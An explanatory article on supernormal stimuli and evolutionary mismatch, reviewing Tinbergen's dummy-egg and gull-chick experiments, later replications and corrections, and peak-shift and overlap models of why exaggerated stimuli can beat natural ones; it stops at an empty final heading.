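# Supernormal stimuli, evolutionary mismatch and the gap between evolved drives and fitness

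## What are supernormal stimuli and evolutionary mismatch?

Some small songbirds lay pale blue eggs dappled with grey, but prefer to sit on a large plaster egg that experimenters have painted bright blue with black polka dots, even though it is so big that they keep sliding off. The plaster egg is a supernormal stimulus, an object or signal that triggers a response more strongly than the natural thing the response evolved for. The term comes from the Dutch ethologist (student of animal behaviour) Niko Tinbergen. *Supernormal Stimuli* (Barrett, 2016) describes how Tinbergen and his students built dummy eggs, butterflies and fish to find out which features set off nurturing, courtship and attack. Some dummies triggered these behaviours more strongly than anything in nature.

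Evolutionary mismatch is a broader idea than supernormal stimuli. It covers any trait that helped reproduction in the conditions where it evolved but does worse in new ones, whether or not an exaggerated stimulus triggers it. An experimenter can demonstrate a supernormal stimulus without measuring reproduction, but a claim of mismatch is about how the trait affects reproduction. Both raise the question of why natural selection, which favors traits that increase reproduction, has left animals and people with preferences that can reduce it.

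### Selection, fitness and drives

Natural selection is the process by which a heritable variant becomes more common over generations because individuals with it leave more offspring than those with another variant. Individuals can also spread their genes by helping relatives, who carry copies of the same genes. Inclusive fitness is an individual's effect on the spread of its genes through both its own offspring and its help to relatives.

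In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection favours such help when rB > C, where r is the relatedness between the two animals (one half for full siblings), B is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and C is the number of offspring the helper gives up. Selection would therefore favour a bird giving up one chick so that its full sister can raise three more, since half of three is more than one.

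Birds rely on drives rather than doing this calculation. A drive is an evolved tendency to seek, prefer or respond to particular things. Each drive is directed at a proxy, something that was correlated with fitness while the drive was evolving. Sweetness, for example, is a proxy for calories, which helped people's ancestors survive and have children.

Selection can build such a drive without giving the animal any representation of fitness, because selection acts on the results of behaviour. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) describes an observation by the ethologist Konrad Lorenz. A domestic hen runs to the rescue when she hears a chick's distress call from behind a screen, but she ignores a chick struggling in plain view under a glass dome that muffles its call. Where calling chicks are usually the hen's own and usually in trouble,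 hens with this response will raise more chicks than hens without it. The response therefore spreads without any hen needing to understand how chicks relate to her genes. Tinbergen thought that, as a general rule, an animal's innate behaviour is a reaction to a few signs and ignores the rest of the scene, including parts that its senses register perfectly well.

Animals also rely on proxies because of timing. Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, point out that an animal often cannot know the consequences of a choice when making it. The cue it uses is therefore usually at least one step removed from the reason selection favoured the choice. A bird picking a territory in April can see fresh leaves, but not how many caterpillars there will be in June, when it has young to feed.

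### How to identify a mismatch

*Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024) reduces every claim of mismatch to three elements: a trait (T), the environment in which it evolved (E1) and another environment (E2). The claim is that the trait does worse in E2 than in E1, where it may have been useful, neutral or even harmful. The scheme applies to cases that otherwise have little in common.

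| Case | Trait (T) | Old environment (E1) | New environment (E2) | Detriment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquatic insects | Attraction to surfaces that reflect polarised light | Ponds and other open water | Solar panels and glass buildings | Eggs end up on dry surfaces |
| Island birds | No fear of mammals | Islands without mammalian predators | The same islands after predators arrive | Heavy losses, sometimes extinction |
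| Human eye | Growth that depends on what the eye focuses on | Outdoor life, with a wide range of distances | Long hours indoors at short range | Poor eyesight |
| RuBisCO, the enzyme that fixes most of the carbon in living things | Sensitivity to oxygen | An early atmosphere without oxygen | The present atmosphere | Chemical damage, which later traits evolved to limit |

Lloyd and colleagues define the ancestral environment separately for each trait, as the set of selection pressures that shaped it, so it has no single date. Some genes that affect human appetite are so old that nematode worms share them, while the ability of some adults to digest milk evolved at least twice within the last several thousand years. "The Stone Age" is therefore a poor name for the ancestral conditions of human eating, because selection shaped each drive in its own range of situations.

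Choosing the trait T also takes care. Atherosclerosis, the fatty hardening of the arteries, may hardly have existed before farming, and a disease absent from E1 cannot be the trait that evolved there. T then has to be the underlying set of traits that produces the disease under a new diet.

To make a full case for mismatch, researchers must identify the population, show that the trait is heritable, and give a mechanism that links the trait to its effects in each environment. They can do this for the insects, because ponds still exist and can be compared with panels. It is harder to do for human drives. Researchers can study the few populations that still live on largely pre-agricultural diets, but, as Lloyd and colleagues concede, nobody can produce a human who dislikes sugar and fat to see how such a person would have fared. Sceptics dismiss many human examples as "just-so stories". The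 tutorial's reply is that a just-so story is merely an untested hypothesis, and that support comes in degrees. That is fair as far as it goes, but it is easier to show that a trait does damage today than to show how it performed in E1, and only evidence about E1 can distinguish a mismatch from a trait that never worked well.

Researchers disagree about how to define mismatch. Lloyd and colleagues reserve the word for detrimental cases, leaving out traits that turn out to be neutral or beneficial in a new environment. A rival definition from the philosophy of biology counts any change in surroundings that keeps a trait from producing the effect for which selection favoured it, and treats whether the animal is worse off as a separate question. For example, mice may have mechanisms for escaping cats. In a place without cats, those mechanisms never produce an escape, so this definition counts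 the case as mismatch even though the mice are better off. Similarly, living indoors and wearing clothes makes people more likely to get sunburnt on the first hot day, but may be good for them on balance.

The two definitions can also give different answers for the island birds. Their fearlessness may have spread because it freed them for other activities, or it may have spread by genetic drift once selection no longer maintained fear. If it spread by drift, selection never favoured fearlessness for anything it did, so there is no selected effect for the new predators to disrupt. Lloyd and colleagues would still call the result a mismatch, but it would not count as one under the rival definition. Claims about drives therefore need separate evidence that the proxy has stopped working and that its failure harms the animal.

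### Distribution shift and exact proxies

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers call the gap between E1 and E2 a distribution shift. This is a change in the range or frequency of situations between selection and later life or, for a trained computer system, between training and use. The range changes when something new appears, such as a solar panel. The frequency changes when familiar situations occur in different proportions or a different order.

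An example of the latter is the seven-month famine that the German occupiers imposed on the Dutch at the end of the Second World War. Decades later, people who had been in the womb during the famine had higher rates of diet-related disease than people born earlier or later. Lloyd and colleagues favour the view that the fetus was not simply injured by hunger but set its metabolism by the food supply it experienced, a response that worked well as long as early hunger predicted later hunger. Humans had known both hunger and plenty before, but had rarely passed so quickly from one to the other.

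An exact proxy favours the same action as fitness would in every situation the animal meets. Suppose the only sweet things in a valley are ripe fruits, and the sweeter fruit is always the better one to eat. An animal that pursues sweetness would take the same bites there as a hypothetical animal that pursues fitness, so an observer couldn't tell them apart. Whether a proxy is exact depends on the environment as well as the drive. If the valley also contained a sweet poisonous berry or a bag of sugar, the two animals would begin to behave differently.

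A proxy can also be inexact when the environment has not changed. Lloyd and colleagues describe insects that, as adults, leave the pond where they hatched and lay their eggs in other ponds. Some ponds contain fish, which is disastrous for the larvae. The insects have evolved to prefer ponds without fish, but this preference is quite unreliable, so some larvae die in every generation even though both kinds of pond stay as common as ever. It is unclear whether this counts as mismatch, and Lloyd and colleagues themselves hesitate to call it that, since scattering eggs may be a way of spreading risk.

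### Two ways for a drive to fail

In an exaggerated cue, a new object triggers the drive more strongly than the natural one does, as when a child pushes away an apple and reaches for toffee. In a severed link, the drive is still satisfied, but the usual reproductive result no longer follows. For example, a couple who use contraception feel ordinary desire for an ordinary partner but don't have a child as a result.

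The closest published match to this division is work on ecological traps, which are settings that animals prefer even though they survive or breed worse there than in an available alternative. Robertson and Hutto describe a hypothetical insect-eating bird that chooses its habitat by the look of fresh green vegetation. Forest managers then spray part of the wood to kill insects. The leaves look the same but the food is gone, so the cue no longer indicates good habitat. If the spray also makes the leaves glisten, the cue gets stronger while the habitat gets worse. A cue can also get stronger without any change in habitat quality. If a species judges sites by their shrubs, very dense planting can make a poor site look better than a good one.

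When the link is broken but the cue is unchanged, the bird cannot tell sprayed trees from unsprayed ones and is equally likely to settle in either. When the cue is exaggerated, the bird prefers the worse place. A choice test will reveal an exaggerated cue, but it can miss a broken link because the animal's preferences have not changed. In that case, only a count of offspring will show that something has gone wrong. The polka-dotted egg combines both failures, since it is more attractive than the bird's own eggs and cannot hatch.

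### Harm and fitness loss

Fitness loss is the reproductive success that an individual gives up by following a drive instead of the best available behaviour. It can occur without harm to health or happiness, and vice versa. Lloyd and colleagues accept both as "detriment". They give the example of a partly genetic disease that appears late in life, which may have a negligible effect on fitness but still be well worth curing. Conversely, a couple who use contraception to stop at one child may be healthier and happier but leave fewer descendants than they could have.

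Figures on heart disease, body weight or distress therefore do not measure fitness loss. To measure it, researchers have to count surviving offspring and compare that number with what another available behaviour would have produced. Strictly, they also have to account for effects on relatives, since a grandparent who dies early can no longer help with grandchildren. Selection acts against a trait only to the extent that it reduces fitness, so Lloyd and colleagues expect mismatches that appear only in old age to persist for a very long time unless people change the environment.

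A strong response to a supernormal stimulus also does not imply a loss of either kind. According to Macmillan's biology textbook, a soccer ball triggers a goose's egg-rolling more strongly than a normal egg does. A goose that rolls a ball back to its nest once may lose only a few minutes.

### Two explanations of the gap

According to the complexity explanation, evolved drives diverge from fitness because a drive aimed at fitness itself was too complex for selection to build. Animals instead evolved simpler drives aimed at proxies, and these diverged from fitness in ancestral conditions as well as in new ones.

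According to the generalization explanation, drives closely matched fitness in the conditions where they evolved. They diverged from it only under distribution shift, when animals and people encountered situations that had played little or no part in shaping those drives.

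## What did Tinbergen and later experimenters find?

### Dummy eggs

Many ground-nesting birds retrieve eggs that have rolled out of the nest, so an experimenter can put two objects near a nest and record which one the bird fetches or sits on. In 1937 Koehler and Zagarus offered a choice of eggs to ringed plovers, small shorebirds whose own eggs have dark brown speckles on a light brown background. The plovers preferred dummies with black speckles on white, a stronger contrast than that of their own eggs. Ghirlanda and Enquist's *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* doesn't give the number of birds tested. It draws only provisional conclusions from the experiment because Koehler and Zagarus did not test other contrasts. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a still stronger contrast would have attracted the plovers more.

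Tinbergen's best-known egg result appears in *The Study of Instinct* (1951). Oystercatchers could choose between an egg the size of their own, one the size of a herring gull's, and one twice as long as the gull's. They usually chose the largest. They also preferred a clutch of five eggs to their usual three. Tinbergen summarised these results in a few sentences and did not report the number of birds or trials.

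The longest series of egg experiments, on herring gulls, had more complicated results than the "bigger is always better" impression given by headlines such as Science News' *Gulls Prefer Super-Egg* (1954). Gerard Baerends, a former pupil of Tinbergen, led the work with Rudolf Drent at the University of Groningen. Ruwet's *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)* (1999) reports that their group offered the gulls pairs of artificial eggs over twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* puts the number of dummy eggs at about two hundred. Baerends and Drent published the findings in 1982, and the psychologist Juan Delius assessed them in a 1984 review of *The Herring Gull and its Egg*.

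The dummies ranged from half to twice the length of a real egg. The gulls were more likely to retrieve larger dummies, but they also had a second, weaker preference for eggs of normal size. Baerends and Drent attributed this to fear of the biggest dummies. The gulls preferred green backgrounds, then brown, yellow, blue and red, even though brown is close to the most common colour of their real eggs. They also retrieved dummies more readily when the background was lighter and the speckles were darker, smaller and more numerous.

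Size, shape, colour and speckling each seemed to add separately to a dummy's appeal. One dummy combined several of the favoured features. It was green, normally proportioned, one and a half times the size of a real egg and covered in dense dark speckles, and the gulls clearly preferred it to real eggs. It resembles the polka-dotted plaster egg of popular accounts, but years of choice tests support this result. Dummies that copied real eggs did worse than real eggs, which makes the preference for the green dummy more convincing. Delius thought that Baerends and Drent had never properly explained why the copies did worse. He also complained that their description of the test procedure, which they likened to playing chess with the gulls, was not clear enough for others to repeat it easily.

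The gulls' preference for lighter eggs also had a limit. Ghirlanda and Enquist report that when the experimenters placed two grey dummies on the rim of a nest, the gulls consistently took the lighter one. But the gulls did not reliably choose a white dummy over even the darker greys.

Popular versions omit some of this detail. According to the University of Groningen's museum page, gulls care little about dots or colour and respond mainly to shape and size. The monograph, however, reports clear preferences in both colour and speckling. Shape also mattered, but less than one might expect. Gulls preferred egg-shaped dummies to cylinders and prisms, but would still retrieve and incubate the odd shapes.

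Other gulls do not necessarily share the herring gull's preferences. Noble and Lehrman, in *Egg Recognition by the Laughing Gull* (1940), worked in a colony of more than 500 laughing gulls in New Jersey. They replaced a bird's nest with two identical nests side by side, one holding normal eggs and the other altered eggs. After each choice they swapped the eggs, in case the bird was returning to a familiar spot. The gulls chose normal eggs in all twelve tests against eggs with blue, red or yellow spots, and in six tests against plaster copies of the same size and similar colouring. The results show that painting brighter spots on an egg is not enough to make it supernormal, but they do not rule out a preference for larger eggs, which Noble and Lehrman did not offer in these tests.

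Neither set of experiments can show how much of an adult's preference is innate. Noble and Lehrman admitted that they did not know their wild birds' histories, and the Groningen gulls came to prefer peculiar dummies after the researchers made the gulls incubate them. Newly hatched chicks are better subjects for this question because an experimenter can hatch them in an incubator and test them before they see a parent.

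### The red patch and the retold experiment

An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch near the tip of the lower half. When its chicks peck at the bill, the parent regurgitates food. In 1947 Tinbergen showed chicks cardboard heads with patches of various colours to find out what made them peck. Textbooks have simplified the result. Macmillan, for instance, calls the red dot "the critical component" that releases pecking.

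Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) point out in *Tinbergen revisited* that the chicks in Tinbergen's first report, from 1948, pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen later blamed a flaw in the method. The experimenters had shown the red-patched head far more often than the others, and he supposed that the chicks had grown tired of it. He adjusted his figures to correct for this. Later still, he described an experiment in which chicks saw every head equally often, although he had never carried it out.

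The discrepancy was discovered because Tinbergen left papers and equipment behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford. Machteld, a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, recalls that ten Cate received the data sheets and cardboard heads. He compared the sheets with Tinbergen's successive publications and found that the accounts increasingly differed from the data, including on when and how the experiment was done. He related this partly to expectancy bias, the tendency of researchers to find what they expect.

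Ten Cate and colleagues then ran both versions of the experiment with replicas of the heads. When they showed the head with the red patch more often than the others, as Tinbergen had done, it did not rank first, and the chicks' interest in it fell disproportionately. When they showed all the heads equally often, the red-patched head ranked first and the others kept the same order. Tinbergen had therefore guessed correctly about both the chicks' preference and the flaw in his method, but his published evidence for the preference was weaker than he made it appear.

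Retellings of the correction have introduced new errors. The blog post *Taking science on faith* (2009) says the chicks pecked more at any other colour than at red, whereas ten Cate and colleagues mention only the black patch as drawing more pecks than red. Acronym Required's *Gulled?* repeats another of ten Cate's points, that undergraduates did most of the original testing.

Early ethologists were relaxed about sample sizes. In *Dilemmas in the Constitution of and Exportation of Ethological Facts*, Burkhardt (2008) describes a 1949 conversation in which Lorenz said that he never attributed a behaviour to a species unless he had seen it at least five times. Tinbergen laughed and said he had often done so after seeing it once. One of their joint experiments held up less well than the red-patch finding. In 1937 they pulled a cardboard bird along a rope above young turkeys. They reported that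 the turkeys were more alarmed when the bird's short end went first, like a hawk's head, than when its long end went first, like a goose's neck. Three American psychologists failed to reproduce the effect with domestic chickens in 1955. Tinbergen and Lorenz fairly objected that chickens are not turkeys, but in 1961 Lorenz's student Wolfgang Schleidt repeated the test with turkeys and found that they responded to the dummy's speed and not to its shape. Two major textbooks of the later 1960s still had the cardboard shapes on their covers.

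### The thin red rod

The gull chick's supernormal stimulus was a separate discovery from the red patch, so the doubts about the patch do not affect it. Tinbergen and Perdeck (1950) modified their model heads one feature at a time and found that chicks pecked more at some of them, such as one with a long, narrow bill. Chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white bands near its sharp end, although it looked nothing like a gull. Tinbergen and Perdeck did not use statistical tests, so for decades it was hard to judge how large or reliable the difference was.

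Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested the rod properly on a close relative of the herring gull. Her main experiments used naive chicks, hatched in an incubator and mostly one or two days old. In one experiment, 31 chicks saw each object once, in random order, for 30 seconds. They pecked the rod 21.7 times on average and a flat cardboard head in profile 17.1 times. This 27 per cent difference was statistically significant but modest, and the ordinary head was still a very effective stimulus.

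Ross-Smith ran two further experiments, each with 22 naive chicks, to test separately the four features that distinguish the rod from a bill. In the first, Ross-Smith added only one feature to each ordinary head. In the second, each altered head had three of the four features. The table gives the average number of pecks in 30 seconds.

| Feature | Head with only this feature added | Head with the other three features |
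|---|---|---|
| White stripes | 17.1 | 14.1 |
| Red bill | 13.9 | 17.6 |
| Extra length | 11.1 | 18.9 |
| Thinness | 10.5 | 22.3 |
| *Ordinary head, for comparison* | *10.4* | *20.1* |
| *Complete rod, for comparison* | *20.9* | *22.0* |

The white stripes raised pecking more than any other single feature, and leaving them out lowered it the most. Red had the second-largest effect, but that effect was too small on its own to be statistically significant. Extra length and thinness had almost no effect by themselves. In the first experiment, the gains from the four features, each measured separately, added up to about 11 pecks, almost exactly the difference between the ordinary head and the rod. Baerends and Drent found the same additive pattern in eggs.

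In the first experiment, chicks pecked the rod twice as often as the ordinary head. In the second, they pecked the ordinary head so often that the difference was not statistically significant. Ross-Smith suggests that the heads with three rod features had excited the chicks, making them peck harder at everything. If so, no single figure can express how much stronger a stimulus the rod is than a bill, because the difference depends on what else a chick has just seen.

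Chicks did not simply want more of each feature. In a test of rods from 1 to 12 millimetres thick, pecking peaked at 3 to 4.5 millimetres and fell off on either side. Most chicks preferred stripes 2 or 3 millimetres wide to narrower or wider ones when the object had three of them, and covering its whole length with stripes brought no consistent gain. The presence of stripes mattered far more than their number. Ten chicks that could choose between a striped and a plain red strip of card gave the striped one about 14 to 16 pecks and the plain one 1 to 3. (Ross-Smith took the chicks in these tests from nests, so they may have had some experience of adults.)

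Newly hatched chicks will peck at a wide range of objects, and the red patch is one of several things that can increase the rate, so it is not critical in the sense that the textbook caption implies. In a test with just nine chicks, Ross-Smith found that they pecked about equally at heads with the features in the wrong places and at heads with no patch.

### A bill or a worm?

Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that the rod exaggerated the parent's bill as a chick first sees it. From below, a bill looks narrow and its red patch like a long streak. Ross-Smith included a cardboard view from below in the experiment with 31 chicks. If the idea were right, this view should have scored between the profile and the rod, but it drew 16.2 pecks, no more than the profile. The rod's effect also grew stronger over the chicks' first two days, whereas an adaptation to the first feed should fade.

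A bigger difficulty is that the chicks of black-headed, laughing and ring-billed gulls also peck supernormally at rods, though their parents have no red patch. The patch probably evolved only once, fairly recently, among the large white-headed gulls. Since chicks of species with and without the patch share the preference, it is unlikely to be an exaggerated response to the patch. More likely, the preference is older, and the patch spread partly because chicks already tended to peck at such things.

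In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, Hailman used cardboard heads modelled on those of Tinbergen and Perdeck to test laughing gulls, which have no red patch on the bill. According to Ross-Smith, the chicks pecked at the bill tip when the head represented their own species, but divided their pecks between the tip and the patch when it represented an American herring gull. They had some tendency to peck at a red patch even though their own parents don't have one.

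Chicks may take the rod for food rather than a bill. Parents bring young chicks small fish and worms, many of which are thin, reddish and segmented. In 1981 Conover and Miller reported that ring-billed gull chicks called when they faced realistic heads but stayed fairly quiet in front of rods, even while pecking them vigorously. Since chicks usually call near their parents, Conover and Miller inferred that the chicks saw the rod as food.

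Ross-Smith found some support for this. When chicks could choose between striped and plain food, they pecked first at the striped items, even when the stripes were just ridges in a piece of pasta. When offered worms, discs and strips, they pecked most at the discs but ate more of the worms. Older chicks that had begun to know their parents lost interest in simple cardboard heads but not in rods, which would be surprising if they took a rod for a parent's bill.

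Other results fit the food explanation less well. Fewer than half of 34 chicks ate any spaghetti, the most rod-like food on offer, while 32 ate pasta hoops and macaroni. Objects sticking out of a model's bill drew pecks away from the red patch, but the model still received fewer pecks in total than the rod, although the objects did not look much like real food. Some chicks in the food-choice tests may also have eaten before. Ross-Smith concluded that the experiments had not confirmed the food explanation, and that the preference might instead be a by-product of how the chick's nervous system works.

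The dispute affects whether the rod is a supernormal stimulus. If chicks peck at rods because they are looking for worms, the natural object to compare with the rod is a worm rather than a bill. A chick that prefers a rod to a bill might merely prefer food to a parent, a preference that would benefit a hungry chick with a worm in front of it.

### Dummy mates

Courtship experiments avoid this ambiguity, because the animal's response usually makes clear what it is responding to. In 1942 Tinbergen published tests that presented male grayling butterflies with paper females in different shades of grey. Ghirlanda and Enquist report that the males flew after darker dummies more often. In 1958 Magnus found that male silver-washed fritillaries, orange butterflies with dark markings, responded most strongly when a female's wing pattern flashed faster than it does in nature.

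Female threespine sticklebacks prefer larger males. When females from a marine population could follow either of two dummy males moving in rough imitation of courtship, they followed the larger one more, even though it was 25 per cent longer than the biggest males in their population. They divided their attention roughly in proportion to the dummies' sizes, so a normal-sized male beside an oversized one would still have received some interest.

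The experimenters did not count offspring, so these tests don't show whether the preferences ever reduced the animals' reproductive success. In nature, a male grayling's preference for darker objects might even lead him to females quickly.

### How general is the effect?

Supernormal responses occur in many kinds of animal. Ross-Smith's list includes pied flycatchers and greylag geese, which respond supernormally to particular eggs, and widowbirds, whose females favour males with artificially lengthened tails. Artificial scents can attract male moths more strongly than natural ones. Some animals prefer features that their own species lacks. Female least auklets, which are small seabirds, are drawn to males with crests, although males of their species have none, and females of one frog species prefer calls with an extra ending that their own males never produce. The effect is therefore not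 limited to gulls, vision or parental care. However, a list of successes leaves out the species and features that experimenters tried without result, so it cannot show how often animals respond in this way.

Within a species, animals respond supernormally to some features but not others. Size, contrast, darkness or lightness, and speed of movement have each produced the effect in at least one species, but it can have limits. Herring gulls, for example, feared very large eggs. Changing an egg's shape seems less likely to produce the effect, since the gulls slightly preferred dummies with normal proportions to broader or longer ones. The colours they liked least could make them abandon incubation.

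Chicks do not prefer a greatly enlarged red patch. Ross-Smith's chicks pecked less at small or blurred patches, but about equally at medium and large ones, both of which were within the range found on real parents. Adding a coloured ring around the patch increased pecking, so the chicks could respond more strongly to a patch, but size alone did not make them do so.

A drive can also favor an alternative over the natural object when nothing about the alternative is exaggerated. Adult Arctic terns have plain red bills in the breeding season and bills with some black in winter. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* (1964) reports that chicks shown models of both pecked less at the plain red bill than at one with a black tip, the winter pattern.

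## Why can an exaggerated object beat the real one?

An animal rarely meets the same object twice, so its responses must carry over to similar objects. Psychologists call this generalization. They study it by training an animal to respond to one stimulus and then presenting others that differ from it by varying amounts. The curve of response strength across these stimuli is called a generalization gradient. After the simplest training, it peaks at or near the familiar stimulus and falls away on both sides. A gradient of this shape can't explain why the speckled green dummies beat real gull eggs, because any change to a real egg would make it less attractive. But the peak can move when the animal has also encountered a stimulus it should ignore.

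### Hanson's pigeons

The classic demonstration is an experiment that H. M. Hanson published in 1959. According to Staddon's *Stimulus Control and Performance*, one group of hungry pigeons pecked at a green light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres (nm) and received food at unpredictable intervals. For a second group, the same light alternated with a slightly yellower one of 570 nm, and pecking at the yellower light earned no food. Hanson then showed both groups a range of wavelengths, most of which neither group had seen in training.

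The first group pecked most at 550 nm, while the second pecked most at about 540 nm, a colour that had never brought them food. In this effect, called peak shift, the strongest response moves from the rewarded stimulus to one further from the unrewarded stimulus. Hanson also varied the unrewarded wavelength and found that the closer it was to 550 nm, the further the peak moved.

The weakest response can shift too, in the opposite direction. This is hard to see when birds barely peck at the unrewarded colour, because their pecking has little room to fall further. Ghirlanda and Enquist describe how Guttman avoided this problem in 1965 by first rewarding six pigeons for pecking at 19 wavelengths between 510 and 600 nm, so that they pecked at all of them. He then trained them to tell 550 from 560 nm. After this training, they pecked least at wavelengths beyond the unrewarded one.

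### Adding and subtracting curves

The psychologist Kenneth Spence had proposed an explanation in 1937, two decades before Hanson's experiment. In his theory, reward builds a tendency to respond to one stimulus (excitation), and the absence of reward builds a tendency not to respond to the other (inhibition). Each tendency spreads to similar stimuli in a bell-shaped curve. The animal's response to any stimulus is the excitation at that point minus the inhibition.

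The theory doesn't require the animal to understand the problem. In the 1920s the Gestalt psychologist Köhler argued that when apes suddenly solve a discrimination problem, they must have reorganised what they see. Spence (1938), in *Gradual Versus Sudden Solutions to Discrimination Problems*, replied that this only restated the puzzle. He argued that the difference in strength between the two stimuli grows with each reward until it outweighs every other influence on the choice.

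The table applies the subtraction to Hanson's wavelengths. The numbers are invented for illustration. Both curves peak at 1 and fall to 0.61 at 20 nm from the peak.

| Wavelength | Excitation from 550 nm | Inhibition from 570 nm | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 nm | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 540 nm | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 550 nm | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 560 nm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| 570 nm | 0.61 | 1.00 | −0.39 |

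Moving from 550 to 540 nm reduces excitation only slightly, because a bell curve is nearly flat at its top, but it removes almost half of the inhibition. Moving further, to 530 nm, reduces excitation more than it reduces inhibition. The peak therefore shifts only a limited distance.

Subtraction correctly predicts the position of the peak but not its height. Every net response in the table is well below 1, yet Hanson's second group pecked more at the rewarded light than the first group did. *Stimulus Control and Performance* attributes the extra pecking to competition for time. A pigeon in a test box also paces and turns about, and if it can do so while the unrewarded light is on, these activities interrupt its pecking less when the rewarded light returns. The response in this model is still a difference between two bell curves, but competition makes the resulting curve taller and steeper.

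Spence's theory also has to assume a shape for the curves, and bell curves don't always fit. When a sound gets louder or a light brighter, the response often keeps rising past the rewarded value, and no sum of bell curves centred on the training stimuli rises endlessly. Simply adding the curves also fails when several stimuli are rewarded. Kalish and Guttman rewarded pigeons for pecking at two colours. When the colours were 30 nm apart, the gradient had two peaks. When they were 10 nm apart, it had a single peak between them, but the birds pecked only slightly more there. Spence's idea has still lasted in modified form. In *The nature of discrimination learning in pigeons*, Pearce, Esber and colleagues tested interacting gradients on a more complex problem, and the results supported a later development of the theory.

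### The overlap model

In 1999, Ghirlanda and Enquist proposed a model that derives the shape of the curves from how the sense organs respond. It represents a stimulus as a list of numbers, one for each receptor cell, such as a light-sensitive cell in the eye. Each number runs from 0 (inactive) to 1 (fully active). For an imaginary eye with two cells, a dim object might produce the list (0.2, 0.5) and a brighter one (0.4, 0.5).

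The overlap of two stimuli is the sum of the products of their activities in each cell. For the dim and bright objects, it is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.33. A stimulus that excites the same cells as an object, but more strongly, can overlap with the object more than the object overlaps with itself. Overlap therefore differs from similarity, because nothing can be more similar to an object than the object itself.

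Suppose that the animal has come to respond to the brighter object, s+, and not to the dimmer one, s−. The model ranks any stimulus s by the difference between its two overlaps:

d(s) = s·s+ − s·s−

| Stimulus | Receptor activity | Overlap with s+ | Overlap with s− | d(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim object (s−) | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Bright object (s+) | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
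| Novel, very bright object | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.16 |

The novel object ranks first even though the animal has never encountered it. The scores show only the order of preference, so a score of 0.16 doesn't mean twice as many pecks as 0.08.

The formula can also be written as d(s) = s·(s+ − s−), so each cell's weight is its activity for s+ minus its activity for s−. Here the first cell has a weight of 0.2 and the second a weight of zero, so extra activity in the first raises the score and activity in the second has no effect. A cell that is more active for s− has a negative weight, so a stimulus that excites it less scores higher.

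Negative weights could explain why ringed plovers preferred eggs with black speckles on white. Ghirlanda and Enquist treat the plover's normal speckled egg as s+ and the brownish-grey ground around the nest as s−. The score then rises as the light parts of an egg get lighter and the dark parts get darker. The model also predicts that a plover will prefer a normal egg to a plain one close to the colour of the ground, and will prefer the plain egg to one with light speckles on a dark background.

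Because the score is a sum over cells, improvements in separate features add up, as they did in the herring gulls' choices of eggs.

### Brighter and greener

The model gives different curves for brightness and for colour. When a light gets brighter, all the cells that respond to it become more active. In the example above, each increase of 0.2 in the first cell's activity adds 0.04 to the score until the cell reaches its limit. The gradient therefore rises from s− to s+ and keeps rising past s+.

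An animal's response can also increase as a stimulus gets weaker. In 1975, Huff and colleagues trained two groups of rats with noises of 78 and 87 decibels, rewarding the first group at the lower level and the second at the higher. The first group responded more as the noise got quieter, and the second as it got louder. The direction depended on which noise the rats had learned to ignore, not on a general liking for loud noise.

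Changing a light's wavelength excites some cells more and others less, while total excitation stays roughly constant. Suppose each cell in a long row is tuned to a slightly different wavelength, and a light excites its best-matched cell to 1 and the neighbour on each side to 0.5. The rewarded light matches cell 4 and the unrewarded one matches cell 5.

| Cell that the test light matches | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
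|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with rewarded light | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap with unrewarded light | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| d(s) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |

The score is highest at cell 3, just beyond the rewarded light, and lowest at cell 6, just beyond the unrewarded one. These are Hanson's shift and Guttman's mirror image of it. The score falls beyond cell 3 because lights far enough from the rewarded one excite none of the same cells. If the unrewarded light matches cell 6 instead of cell 5, the peak returns to cell 4, which fits Hanson's finding that closer unrewarded colours produce larger shifts.

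The peak also stays at cell 4 if the unrewarded stimulus is darkness, which barely excites any cell. Jenkins and Harrison found the equivalent result for sound in 1960. They rewarded pigeons for pecking during a 1000-hertz tone but not during silence. The birds then pecked most at tones around 1000 hertz, and pecked no more during very different tones than during silence.

Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed how insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including humans, respond to variations on a familiar stimulus. They found two patterns, which were largely the same whether the response was learned or inherited, and whether the animal was feeding, drinking or finding its way. When a variation only rearranged the stimulation, as with colour, the response peaked close to the familiar stimulus and was not much stronger there than to the familiar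 stimulus itself. When intensity changed, some novel stimuli produced considerably stronger responses than familiar ones. This suggests that the most powerful supernormal stimuli will usually have more or less of something, rather than a different colour or pitch.

The review found no difference in principle between what psychologists call peak shift and what ethologists call supernormal stimulation. Zebra finches show how similar the two can be. Young males learn to tell the sexes apart from their parents' appearance, and Vos found in 1995 that they later preferred females whose beaks differed in colour from their father's even more than their mother's did. The males acquire this exaggerated preference through experience.

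### Cases the overlap model cannot handle

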